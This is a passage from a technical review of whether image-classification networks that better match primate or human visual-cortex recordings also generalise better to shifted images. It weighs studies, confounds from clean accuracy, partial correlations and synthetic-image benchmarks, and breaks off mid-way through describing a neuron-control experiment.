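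The same procedure works on a monkey, with the responses of IT recording sites in place of the activations. *Primate Inferotemporal Cortex Neurons Generalize Better to Novel Image Distributions*, a 2022 workshop poster by Gusti Bagus, Marques and colleagues, reported results for 71 sites from an earlier version of the project. A decoder trained on these sites was correct 73% of the time on the training style and 68% on the held-out styles. The team then sampled enough units from each artificial network to match the 73%. These units averaged 60% on the held-out styles, and sampling more or fewer of them did not close the gap with IT.

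The 2024 paper used electrode arrays in two macaques and also compared the decoder with people. A few dozen sites are a tiny sample of IT, so the team fitted logarithmic curves of accuracy against the number of sites and training images, then extrapolated. They estimated that a decoder with about 800 sites and 1,000 training images would match human accuracy on the new styles.

That estimate is an extrapolation. The team checked the method against a larger set of real HvM recordings, but only for the training style. In the comparison on new styles, they left out styles without human data and styles where the curve overestimated accuracy within the measured range. Nobody knows how many cartoons and sketches the human participants had seen before, which complicates the human benchmark. The evidence that a fixed decoder on monkey IT transfers to new styles is good, but the evidence that it equals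 human performance is weaker.

Across 155 models from Brain-Score, the team found a correlation of r = 0.46 between IT predictivity and average accuracy on the 12 styles. They also fitted an exponential curve, y = 0.51e^(0.26x), where x is the IT score and y the accuracy. Its r² is 0.22, so the IT score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the network with the higher IT score generalises better in about 65% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

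The differences in accuracy are also small. As the networks' IT scores increase from about 0.1 to 0.6, the fitted curve rises from 52% to 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Extending the curve to a perfect IT score of 1 gives only 66%, and the trend may not hold that far beyond the data. Most of these networks performed near chance, and the correlation largely describes how far above it they got.

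The same paper also tests for a causal effect by fine-tuning a network to be more IT-like, rather than comparing existing networks. It appeared as a short conference poster paper in August 2024, and no full-length version seems to have followed. That explains why some details, such as accuracy on each style, are missing.

### Differences between the two studies

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a correlation.

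| | Ren and Bashivan | Gusti Bagus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brain area | V4 | IT |
| Images behind the brain score | Rendered objects on natural backgrounds; synthetic patterns | Brain-Score's IT images, which include rendered objects on natural backgrounds |
| Networks | 33 with a classifier, out of 38 | 155 from Brain-Score |
| Readout | Each network's own ImageNet classifier | A new ten-class decoder, fitted on HvM |
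| Test images | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-C | 12 styles, from silhouettes to colour photographs |
| Outcome | Share of images with the correct label | Share of correct choices between two classes |
| Result | No significant correlation in eight tests | r = 0.46 |

The readout may be the most important difference between the two studies. Ren and Bashivan used each network's own trained classifier, so they measured robustness in the usual sense, on images unlike the network's training photographs. In the IT study, images count as unfamiliar if they differ from those used to train the decoder. Colour photographs are therefore a new style, because the decoder was trained on rendered objects, even though most networks in such pools were trained on millions of colour photographs. A network could do badly on this test because a decoder trained on rendered objects transfers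 poorly to photographs, and still classify photographs very well with its own classifier.

A fresh decoder also removes a possible source of failure in the ImageNet classifier, which must choose among as many as 1,000 categories, many of them very similar. A network might represent a painted dog well and still choose the wrong breed. The ten-class decoder, which compares two classes at a time, comes closer to measuring what the layer represents. That suits a study of IT, but it makes the result a weaker guide to accuracy on ImageNet-R.

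The paintings, cartoons and sketches resemble parts of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. None of the 12 styles involves noise, blur or weather, so the positive result provides no evidence about ImageNet-C. Of the two results, only Ren and Bashivan's null result applies to corruptions.

Another important difference is that the V4 study's naturalistic scores lay in a narrow band, which tends to shrink a correlation, while the IT scores covered a much wider range. Narrow ranges are a general problem for scores that rely on a fitted map. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the best models with a linear fit matched human fMRI data at least as well as one person's brain matched another's in almost every region, which left little room to tell good models apart.

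The difference in brain area could also explain the disagreement. IT is the later area, and the monkey decoder shows that its responses support recognition across styles, so IT scores might be expected to be more informative about generalisation than V4 scores. But neither team scored the same networks on both areas against the same test, so the two studies cannot separate the effect of area from the effects of readout, images and choice of networks.

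### How much the sample sizes can explain

Part of the disagreement could be chance. We can estimate how much by using Fisher's transformation to convert each correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of approximately 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of networks.

In the IT study, the correlation was 0.46 across 155 networks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.58 (Fisher z = 0.497, standard error 0.081). A true correlation of zero is very unlikely, and so is one as strong as 0.7.

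For the V4 study, 33 networks give a standard error of 0.183, more than twice as large, so a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to be significant. If the true correlation with one of the four test sets was 0.46, as in the IT study, a sample of 33 would have produced a significant result about 78% of the time, compared with about 40% for a true correlation of 0.3. Ren and Bashivan would therefore probably have detected a relation as strong as the one in IT, but would more often than not have missed a correlation of 0.3, which might still interest an engineer.

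All eight tests were non-significant, which makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for one test. But the tests are far from independent, because they use the same 33 networks, and networks that do well on ImageNet-R tend to do well on ImageNet-Sketch.

One significant result and one non-significant result do not by themselves show that the underlying correlations differ. A coefficient of 0.11 or higher on a test set in the V4 study would not differ significantly, at the 5% level, from 0.46 over 155 networks. The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest, and a modest positive correlation of around 0.3 would fit both reasonably well.

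These calculations treat every network as independent, which makes both studies' results look more precise than they are. In the V4 pool, 21 of the 33 networks shared the ResNet50 design. If the 155 Brain-Score models included so many near-copies that only 50 were effectively independent, the interval around 0.46 would widen to between 0.21 and 0.65, which still excludes zero.

### The shared image set and the missing control for accuracy

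The IT study may have two design biases, which a larger sample cannot fix. The first is that the HvM images both train the decoder and contribute to the IT score plotted against its accuracy. According to Linsley and colleagues, Brain-Score has three IT datasets, and Schrimpf and colleagues describe a system that gives each benchmark equal weight. Gusti Bagus and colleagues do not specify whether they used the HvM benchmark alone or the average, but HvM contributes in either case.

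The overlap could raise the correlation without any real link between IT-likeness and generalisation. A layer that separates the HvM objects well, whatever their position and pose, will probably predict IT responses to those images well, because IT neurons also distinguish the objects. It will also help the decoder, which learns from the same kind of images. Some of that advantage would carry over to the test styles, especially the four that came from HvM.

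Kubilius and colleagues compared networks' IT scores on the HvM images with their scores on recordings from new monkeys. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87 when the new monkeys saw some of the same images, but at 0.57 when they saw ordinary photographs. The photograph recordings were noisier, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, the drop suggests that a sizeable part of a network's IT score is specific to HvM.

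Recomputing the IT scores from responses to other images would help settle the matter, as would leaving the four HvM-derived styles out of the average. Neither analysis appears in the 2024 paper. The monkey result does not have this problem because it involves no model score. It tests whether a decoder trained on IT responses to HvM images works on cartoons.

The other possible source of bias is clean accuracy, an obvious confounder. Gusti Bagus and colleagues report only the raw correlation, with no control for how well the networks recognise ordinary photographs or how well the decoder does on held-out HvM images. Kubilius and colleagues found that Brain-Score's overall score correlated at 0.90 with ImageNet accuracy among networks below 70% accuracy. A pool that includes many weak networks could therefore show a correlation between brain scores and almost any measure of recognition.

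Among more accurate networks, the bias could run the other way. Kubilius and colleagues found no significant correlation above 70% accuracy, and Linsley and colleagues found that, across 104 networks on Brain-Score, IT predictivity fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. If many of the 155 networks are in this more accurate group, clean accuracy may be hiding part of the link between IT scores and generalisation. A partial correlation, which removes the part of both measures that clean accuracy predicts, would show which effect is larger.

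## How much of the correlation is explained by ordinary accuracy?

Ordinary accuracy explains nearly all of the correlation on ImageNet-V2. A network's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is almost a fixed function of its accuracy on the original ImageNet images, so any score that rises with clean accuracy will also rise with ImageNet-V2 accuracy, whether or not it is related to robustness. Clean accuracy explains less on renditions, sketches and some corruptions, and how much it explains there depends heavily on which networks are compared.

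### The line between clean and shifted accuracy

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which they had built, with their accuracy on the original test. Networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. The results fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

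A network with 75% accuracy on the original test set should get about 63% on the new one. Because the slope is above 1, better networks lost slightly less accuracy. If networks had overfit to the old test set, the most heavily tuned recent ones would have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, extended the comparison to 204 networks and 213 test conditions. They fitted the line only to the 78 networks that had ordinary ImageNet training and no special technique for robustness. Clean accuracy accounted for practically all the variance on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and 95% on ObjectNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found an r² of 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 with 219 networks. In their experiments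 on CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version of it, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line. Even methods that predate deep learning, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fell on the same line.

Some shifts do not follow this pattern. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Miller and colleagues found a close linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy for fog (r² = 0.990), a slightly looser one for brightness (0.940), and no regular one for Gaussian noise. On tissue images, networks with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. On ImageNet-A, the relationship bends because the dataset's makers kept only photographs that a ResNet50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet50 score near chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level,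 each extra percentage point of clean accuracy comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary networks. One gets 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and the other gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points where the first loses five. To separate robustness from accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

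ρ = (accuracy under shift) − β(clean accuracy)

where β is the accuracy under shift that an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy would be expected to have. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b come from a linear regression on the baseline networks. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so predictions stay between those limits. The 2019 line, which was fitted to raw percentages, would predict a negative shifted accuracy for any network with clean accuracy below about 18%. With w = 1 and b = −0.55, values invented to resemble ImageNet-V2, a network with 75% clean accuracy has an expected shifted accuracy of 63.4%. If it gets 66%, its effective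 robustness is 2.6 points.

Effective robustness varies very little on ImageNet-V2. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet50, the largest gain that Taori and colleagues highlight is 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 categories of images. On ImageNet-R the largest was 29.1 points. Once clean accuracy is known, a brain score can therefore explain almost nothing more on ImageNet-V2, but it could explain a lot on ImageNet-R.

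A network can also have high effective robustness because its clean accuracy is low. On a test that picks the worst frame from a short stretch of video, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the versions without adversarial training. Since adversarial training also tends to improve the match to V1, V1 scores could correlate with effective robustness even if the networks with high V1 scores are less accurate on the shifted images.

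Taori and colleagues also checked whether robustness to one kind of shift predicts robustness to another. Across the networks outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Networks trained on other data

The line for ImageNet-V2 has held up well since 2021, but the lines for other shifts have held up less well as networks trained on captioned internet images, such as CLIP, have become more common. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that effective robustness depends on the kind of training images, and that changing only their number alters accuracy but not effective robustness.

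Shi and colleagues tested how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted images, using 107 networks trained on ImageNet, on 15 million captioned pictures from the LAION collection, or on mixtures of the two. A linear fit on ImageNet accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), but it explained only 22% of the variance on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch. When they added accuracy on held-out LAION pictures as a second predictor, the fit explained 98% of the variance on ImageNet-R and 94% on ImageNet-Sketch. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the LAION-trained networks, meaning their accuracy above what the fit predicts, fell from 5.96 points to zero.

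Whether this means that the LAION networks were never more robust is debatable. Internet pictures may well include many drawings and renditions, which would make the shifted test sets less different from these networks' training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether those test sets still count as unfamiliar for such networks. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy is not enough when the networks being compared were trained on different data. If CLIP-style networks have unusual brain scores, as they did for V4 in Ren and Bashivan's comparison, the difference in training data can create or hide a correlation between brain scores and robustness.

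Networks with higher clean accuracy do not always do better under shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes cases in which the network with the best clean accuracy is not the one with the best shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) traces one such reversal to wrong training labels combined with misleading cues, such as a colour that usually goes with a particular digit. In its satellite-image experiment, the reversal disappeared when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

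Errors in the test labels can also change measured effective robustness. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) fitted a logit line to 67 ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, and measured the effective robustness of 22 image-text networks against it. The networks averaged −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected labels. Their order also changed considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.51 between the two sets of results. On a test set like this, label errors could weaken or distort any correlation between effective robustness and brain scores.

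### Partial correlation

A partial correlation answers the same question directly for a brain score, by correlating what a linear regression on clean accuracy leaves unexplained in each measure. Write B for the brain score, S for accuracy under shift and C for clean accuracy. Then

r(B,S | C) = [r(B,S) − r(B,C) · r(C,S)] / √[(1 − r(B,C)²)(1 − r(C,S)²)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain score correlates at 0.50 with shifted accuracy and at 0.55 with clean accuracy, while clean and shifted accuracy correlate at 0.90. The partial correlation between brain score and shifted accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, is then (0.50 − 0.495) / 0.364, or about 0.01. The brain score would add almost nothing to what clean accuracy already predicts about robustness. If the brain score correlated at only 0.20 with clean accuracy and the other two correlations stayed the same, the partial correlation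 would be 0.32 / 0.427, or about 0.75.

Controlling for clean accuracy can reverse a conclusion. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the images, larger networks did better under shift. After removing the effect of clean accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy within one family of networks, DeiT3, was −0.358. Size helped only by making the networks more accurate in general. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses partial correlations for the same reason, since language models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on every unfamiliar test.

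Gusti Bagus and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.46 between IT predictivity and accuracy on new image styles. By the same formula, controlling for clean accuracy would reduce this to zero if the correlations of clean accuracy with IT predictivity and with style accuracy multiplied to 0.46, for instance if both were about 0.68. If clean accuracy correlated negatively with IT predictivity but positively with style accuracy, controlling for it would instead strengthen the correlation.

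Some of the earlier results already account for clean accuracy. The correlation between V1 predictivity and adversarial robustness remained after robustness was divided by clean accuracy, and the comparison of 70 networks with human fMRI recordings used effective robustness.

### Do more accurate networks match the brain better?

The correlation of 0.90 below 70% ImageNet accuracy, and the lack of one above it, came from a pool to which Kubilius and colleagues had deliberately added low-accuracy networks. Besides well-known designs, it included "BaseNets", small networks similar to AlexNet and saved at various stages of training. Half-trained networks recognise little and match the brain poorly, so they produce a steep rise in Brain-Score with accuracy. At the top of the range, PNASNet had 82.9% accuracy but ranked only 13th on the overall Brain-Score. The team's own network, CORnet-S, reached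 its best Brain-Score at 73.1% accuracy, and further training raised its accuracy to 74.4% but did not improve the score.

Kubilius and colleagues warned that training recipes might explain part of the disconnect. Some recipes add extra classifiers during training or soften the training labels, which hardly affects ImageNet accuracy but makes a network's features less useful for other tasks. Networks related to PNASNet were among those affected.

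Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, removed many of these differences by training over 600 networks themselves. They varied the design, the size and the number of training images, from one per category to the full dataset, and scored the networks on benchmarks for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. They then fitted curves to the scores, with c as the total number of training operations divided by 10¹³:

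neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 · c^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 · c^(−0.06)

The neural curve levels off at 0.48 as training computation increases, while the behavioural curve approaches a perfect score. By these formulas, raising the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations would lift the neural score from 0.42 to 0.46 and the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

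Behavioural scores also closely tracked accuracy on held-out images, while neural scores rose and then levelled off. Extra computation improved IT scores more than V4 scores, and V1 scores least. Accuracy is therefore more likely to confound a correlation between behavioural scores and robustness than one between V1 scores and robustness, at least among networks like these.

### Decision variable correlation

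*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports the most negative result, using a different kind of score that compares how a network and a monkey separate two categories, such as boats and cars. The method reduces the activity of each to 25 principal components, then finds the direction that best separates the two categories. Each image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the activity favours one category over the other. The score is the correlation between the monkey's and the network's decision variables for images of the same category, averaged over all categories and pairs, with a correction for noise. Two observers with equal accuracy can get a low score if they find different images ambiguous.

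The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques viewing rendered objects on natural backgrounds, with 100 neurons per animal. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57, while those of 43 ImageNet-trained networks correlated with the monkeys' at only 0.29 on average. More accurate networks tended to match the monkeys less well (r = −0.70, with a 95% interval of about −0.83 to −0.51 if we treat the networks as independent). Nine adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27, and 13 networks trained on larger datasets matched the monkeys no better than the ImageNet-trained ones.

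This is strong evidence that higher accuracy didn't make these networks' category decisions more monkey-like, but weaker evidence about neural predictivity. The study always used the layer just before the classifier's output, whereas neural predictivity studies usually pick whichever layer fits the brain best. An accurate network might specialise its last layers for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and still have a middle layer that predicts IT well. However, Linsley and colleagues found that IT predictivity declined among more accurate networks, which is consistent with this study's result.

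### The positive reports of 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers report that better networks match the human brain more closely. Both use the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large set of fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-category test, predicted brain activity better. The paper calls this accuracy "generalization", but it is measured on clean images, so the result provides no evidence about shifted ones. Most of the analysis used one family of networks, ConvNeXt, whose members differ mainly in size and training data. Increasing either improved both accuracy and the match to the brain, which would produce a positive correlation within the family. The correlation was slightly weaker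 but still significant in a mixed set of 51 networks from four families.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, went further and included shifted test sets. They compared 594 vision networks with the recordings of four people by centred kernel alignment, which, like RSA, compares the relations between images in two systems and needs no fitted map. The match to the brain correlated with accuracy as follows:

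| Test set | Correlation with brain match |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.46 |

Brain match thus correlates with accuracy on shifted images about as strongly as with clean accuracy. Shen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training for accuracy pushes networks towards brain-like solutions. They don't report partial correlations or effective robustness with these results, so the table cannot show a link to robustness in particular.

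### How the choice of networks flips the sign

A curve that rises and then flattens or falls can produce almost any correlation, depending on where the networks lie along it. For example, if a brain score rose by one point for each point of accuracy up to 70% and then fell by half a point for each further point, networks at 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy would give a correlation of +1, and networks at 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% would give −1. All seven networks together would give +0.86, because the weaker networks span a much wider range of accuracy and so have more influence on the correlation.

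The real pools seem to behave similarly. Those with half-trained networks, or networks trained on a handful of images per category, have a long rising stretch. Pools of recent, well-trained networks sit mostly on the plateau, where differences in design or training data determine how the networks rank. One weak family can also widen a pool's range, as in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, where the Taskonomy networks consistently matched human brain activity worse than all the others.

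The range cannot be the whole explanation. The 594 networks of Shen and colleagues include many modern ones and still give a positive correlation, while the 43 networks in the decision variable study give a strongly negative one. The two studies also differ in species, brain areas and comparison method, and nobody seems to have scored one pool of networks with both methods to see which difference matters. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a weak U-shaped relation between networks' alignment with human representations and their ImageNet accuracy.

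### What is left for ImageNet-V2 and the other shifts

No population study seems to have correlated neural predictivity, with its fitted map, with accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The 0.52 from Shen and colleagues is the nearest result. It could hardly have come out differently. A partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so the formula above limits r(B,S) to the range

r(B,C) · r(C,S) ± √[(1 − r(B,C)²)(1 − r(C,S)²)]

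An r² of 0.996 between clean and ImageNet-V2 accuracy means an r of 0.998. A brain score that correlates at 0.53 with clean accuracy must then correlate at between 0.48 and 0.58 with ImageNet-V2 accuracy. This calculation is approximate, because Miller and colleagues measured the 0.996 on other networks and a transformed scale. By the same arithmetic, how well the 43 networks in the decision variable study match the monkeys would have to correlate at between about −0.74 and −0.65 with ImageNet-V2 accuracy. Brain-like networks would therefore look robust in the first pool and fragile in the second, in both cases because of clean accuracy.

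The partial correlation on ImageNet-V2 is almost impossible to determine precisely. The figures from Shen and colleagues give −0.17, but the published correlations are rounded to two decimals, and that rounding alone could move the result anywhere from −0.35 to 0.02.

The other test sets allow a rough estimate. In the 2023 comparison with human representations, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on ImageNet-R, 0.86 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.81 on ImageNet-A. If the same values held for the 594 networks, the partial correlations between brain match and shifted accuracy, controlling for ImageNet accuracy, would be about 0.18, 0.17 and 0.06. These are much lower than the raw correlations of 0.46 to 0.53, though probably not zero for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A pool with many LAION-trained networks would have a weaker correlation between clean and shifted accuracy. If that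 correlation were 0.5, the partial correlation on ImageNet-R would be 0.35, but some of that could reflect training data.

These adjustments for clean accuracy may remove part of a real effect if brain-likeness improves robustness partly by improving accuracy. Shen and colleagues offer some support for this possibility. In the vision networks they followed through training, the match to the brain reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of training, while accuracy climbed more gradually. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary precursor to high performance. But this order is weak evidence of causation, since early training could build general-purpose features that raise the brain match first and accuracy later.

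The objection makes little difference to someone choosing a network. Measuring clean accuracy takes labelled photographs and no brain recordings, so a brain score is useful for predicting robustness only if it adds information beyond clean accuracy. The partial correlation measures whether it does.

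## Does the answer depend on the brain region and on the images shown to the brain?

The answer seems to depend on both, but the only direct evidence is a conference poster, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, which Bhavin Choksi and three colleagues presented in May 2026. They found that a model's similarity to V1 and V2 was associated with its robustness to texture changes whichever images people had seen in the scanner, but similarity to V4 and IT was associated with robustness only if people had seen synthetic images.

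### The 70-network comparison

Choksi and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 70 ImageNet-trained networks on several shifted test sets. They then used RSA to compare each network with human fMRI responses to natural images and, separately, to synthetic ones. This design addresses two confounders that weaken other population studies. Effective robustness excludes whatever clean accuracy predicts, and training on drawings from the internet cannot explain the result because all the networks were trained on ImageNet.

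| Brain areas | Responses to natural images | Responses to synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Similarity correlates with robustness to texture-based shifts | Similarity correlates with robustness to texture-based shifts |
| V4 and IT | No reliable correlation with robustness | Similarity correlates with robustness |

No full paper seems to have followed, and the abstract lacks most of the details needed to judge the result, including the correlation coefficients. With 70 networks, any correlation above about 0.24 is significant at the 5% level, and a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6% of the variance, so the reported links could be anywhere from weak to strong. Choksi and colleagues also do not name the fMRI datasets or the shifted test sets. "Texture-based" might mean sketches, renditions or photographs repainted in another style, and it is unclear whether the tests included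 noise, blur or fog.

Chance is a bigger concern for V4 and IT than for V1 and V2. Four areas, two kinds of image and, say, five test sets would give 40 correlations, and about two would pass the 5% test by luck even if no relation existed. Luck is unlikely to produce a consistent pattern in V1 and V2 across both kinds of image. In V4 and IT, however, the pattern is that the correlation was significant for one kind of image but not the other. If IT similarity correlated with robustness at 0.30 on synthetic images and 0.15 on natural ones, only the 0.30 would be significant with 70 networks, but a gap of that size is usually within sampling error.

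A weak correlation on natural images could also exist but have gone undetected. Rough estimates of the partial correlation between brain match and accuracy on shifted images, based on the 594 networks of Shen and colleagues, range from 0.06 to 0.18. A test on 70 networks would detect a true correlation of 0.18 only about a third of the time.

By contrast, Ren and Bashivan found no significant correlation between V4 scores on synthetic images and accuracy on any of four shifted test sets. They used monkeys, a fitted map, 33 networks and raw accuracy, so the disagreement has many possible explanations.

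### Why natural photographs leave so much undecided

Many features occur together in ordinary photographs, such as fur and a rounded head. Suppose an IT neuron responds to the outline of the head and a network's unit responds to the fur. Their responses will rise and fall together across a thousand photographs, so the unit will predict the neuron well. A line drawing of a cat has the outline without the fur, so the unit will fail to predict the neuron's response to it.

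Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. An encoding model, meaning a network plus its fitted map, predicts a neuron's response as w·x, where x holds the network's features for an image and w the fitted weights. If the fitted weights are wrong by d, the extra squared error over a set of images is dᵀΣd, where Σ is the covariance of the features across those images. If a feature hardly varies across the images, the fit can get its weight badly wrong with almost no increase in error.

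A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of images can matter. A neuron responds only to feature a. One model predicts its response as a, and another as a + b. Across photographs, a and b are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01. The second model's predictions then correlate with the neuron's responses at 1/√1.01, or 0.995, which is too close to the first model's 1 for any realistic experiment to tell the models apart. In synthetic images where a and b are still uncorrelated but vary equally, the correlation falls to 1/√2, or 0.71.

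Wang and colleagues point out that fine detail contributes little variance to natural images, so the weights on high-frequency features are among the least certain. Pixel noise adds a lot of the fine detail that photographs mostly lack, so a network that relies on fine detail could score as well on photographs as one that doesn't, and then fail on noisy images. The prediction about noisy images is conjecture, because the theory is about predicting and driving neurons, whereas accuracy on noisy images depends on the network's own classifier.

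The regression argument also does not apply directly to the poster, because basic RSA fits no weights. But two networks that use different features can still produce similar tables of dissimilarities if those features vary together across the images.

### The same encoding models on other images

The best human data for testing this are in NSD-synthetic, a companion to the Natural Scenes Dataset. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, scanned the eight people from the original dataset while they looked at another 284 images. These included 112 spiral gratings, 64 images of coloured noise, other kinds of noise, single words, scenes at reduced contrast, and scenes turned upside down or redrawn as lines. The team fitted linear maps from network features to brain responses to natural scenes, then used these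 maps to predict responses to held-out scenes and the new images.

Predictions were worse on the synthetic images throughout the visual cortex, by an amount that depended on the type of image. A vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, explained about 40% of the explainable variance for manipulated scenes but only 13% for spiral gratings. Part of the drop is an artefact of testing natural scenes in the same scanning sessions used for fitting. When Gifford and colleagues used separate sessions, the score fell by 6.5 percentage points on natural scenes and barely changed on synthetic images.

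The synthetic images also separated networks that natural scenes had left close together:

| Networks compared | Natural scenes | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | AlexNet better in lower areas, the transformer in higher ones, by at most 10 points | Transformer better in lower and higher areas, by up to 25 points |
| ResNet50 trained with labels and MoCo | MoCo better in lower areas, the labelled version in higher ones, by at most 5 points | MoCo better in lower and higher areas, by up to 10 points |

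MoCo has the same ResNet50 design but learns without labels, by matching altered versions of the same photograph. Gifford and colleagues suggest that it does better on synthetic images because its training included greyscale and blurred pictures, which resemble them. If so, training on altered pictures could explain a correlation between brain scores on synthetic images and robustness, since such training often helps networks cope with altered test images too. Choksi and colleagues held the dataset constant, but it is unclear from their abstract whether they also held constant the alterations used in training.

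Other results with synthetic images are mixed. *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, a set of conference abstracts, includes a test of 126 encoding models for areas selective for faces, places and bodies, without refitting them. Models fitted on large natural datasets generalised better than those fitted on small ones, but they failed to predict responses to synthetic images and to video. By contrast, *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) measured how fully a model recovers the patterns in a region's responses, and found that trained networks kept high scores on NSD-synthetic, while the scores of untrained networks varied more with their design. Synthetic images therefore do not always distinguish between good networks, and the result depends on the measure.

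### Smaller shifts and swapped backgrounds

An encoding model can also fail on natural images. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built MacaqueITBench in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*. It contains recordings, mostly from IT, of seven macaques that saw 8,233 different natural images over 109 sessions. For each session, they sorted the images by one simple property, such as contrast or colour saturation. They fitted the map on three quarters of the images and tested it on the quarter with the highest values. For comparison, they also held out a random quarter.

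Across eight networks and five image properties, predictivity on the shifted images was between 20% and 66% of its level on the random ones. The lowest figure came from a vision transformer tested on highly saturated images, and the highest from CLIP on images with a high colour temperature. These are ratios of squared correlations, so a score at 20% of its usual level means the correlation fell to about 45% of its own. Predictivity dropped more when the test images were farther from the closest images in the fitting set, measured in ResNet18 features. Across all property-based splits, this distance correlated with predictivity at −0.45.

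Madan and colleagues did not test images that were unfamiliar to the networks themselves, and they think their images plausibly resembled the networks' training data. The failures therefore probably came from the fitted map, and they are not evidence that the networks would misclassify a saturated photograph. The networks' ranking by IT score also changed drastically from one shift to another, which matters for population studies. If that ranking depends on which photographs the researchers hold out, so does any correlation between IT score and robustness.

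Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined what drives the IT score in the recordings behind Brain-Score's original benchmark, which includes pictures of some objects in the same pose on different backgrounds. They fitted the regression as usual. In the control condition, the network and the monkey saw identical pictures. In the swap condition, the network saw the same object in the same pose, but on a different background from the one the monkey saw. For 168 image pairs and four networks, the swap cut the score by more than half.

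If IT neurons ignored backgrounds, the swap should have made no difference, because the background would have been irrelevant noise in both conditions. The neurons must therefore respond to the backgrounds too, or to something that varies with them, so a network that predicts these responses is not wrong about IT. But an IT score that depends this much on backgrounds is a poor measure of how a network represents objects, and a robust network has to recognize the object in fog or in a painting. Malhotra and Bowers warn that the remaining score may not reflect object recognition either, since the network could be using the object's surface texture.

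### Images synthesised to drive neurons

A stricter test uses the encoding model to design the images. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one, using recordings from face-selective parts of IT. The experiment went as follows:

1. They recorded responses to natural photographs and fitted an encoding model for each network and recording site, using 800 photographs. Many sites had nearly identical scores on held-out photographs under both networks.
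2. For the five most reliable sites, they took ten photographs and altered each one in 11 steps, so that the model predicted a response from well below the original to well above it.
3. The next day they showed the altered images to the same monkey and correlated the intended responses with the measured ones.

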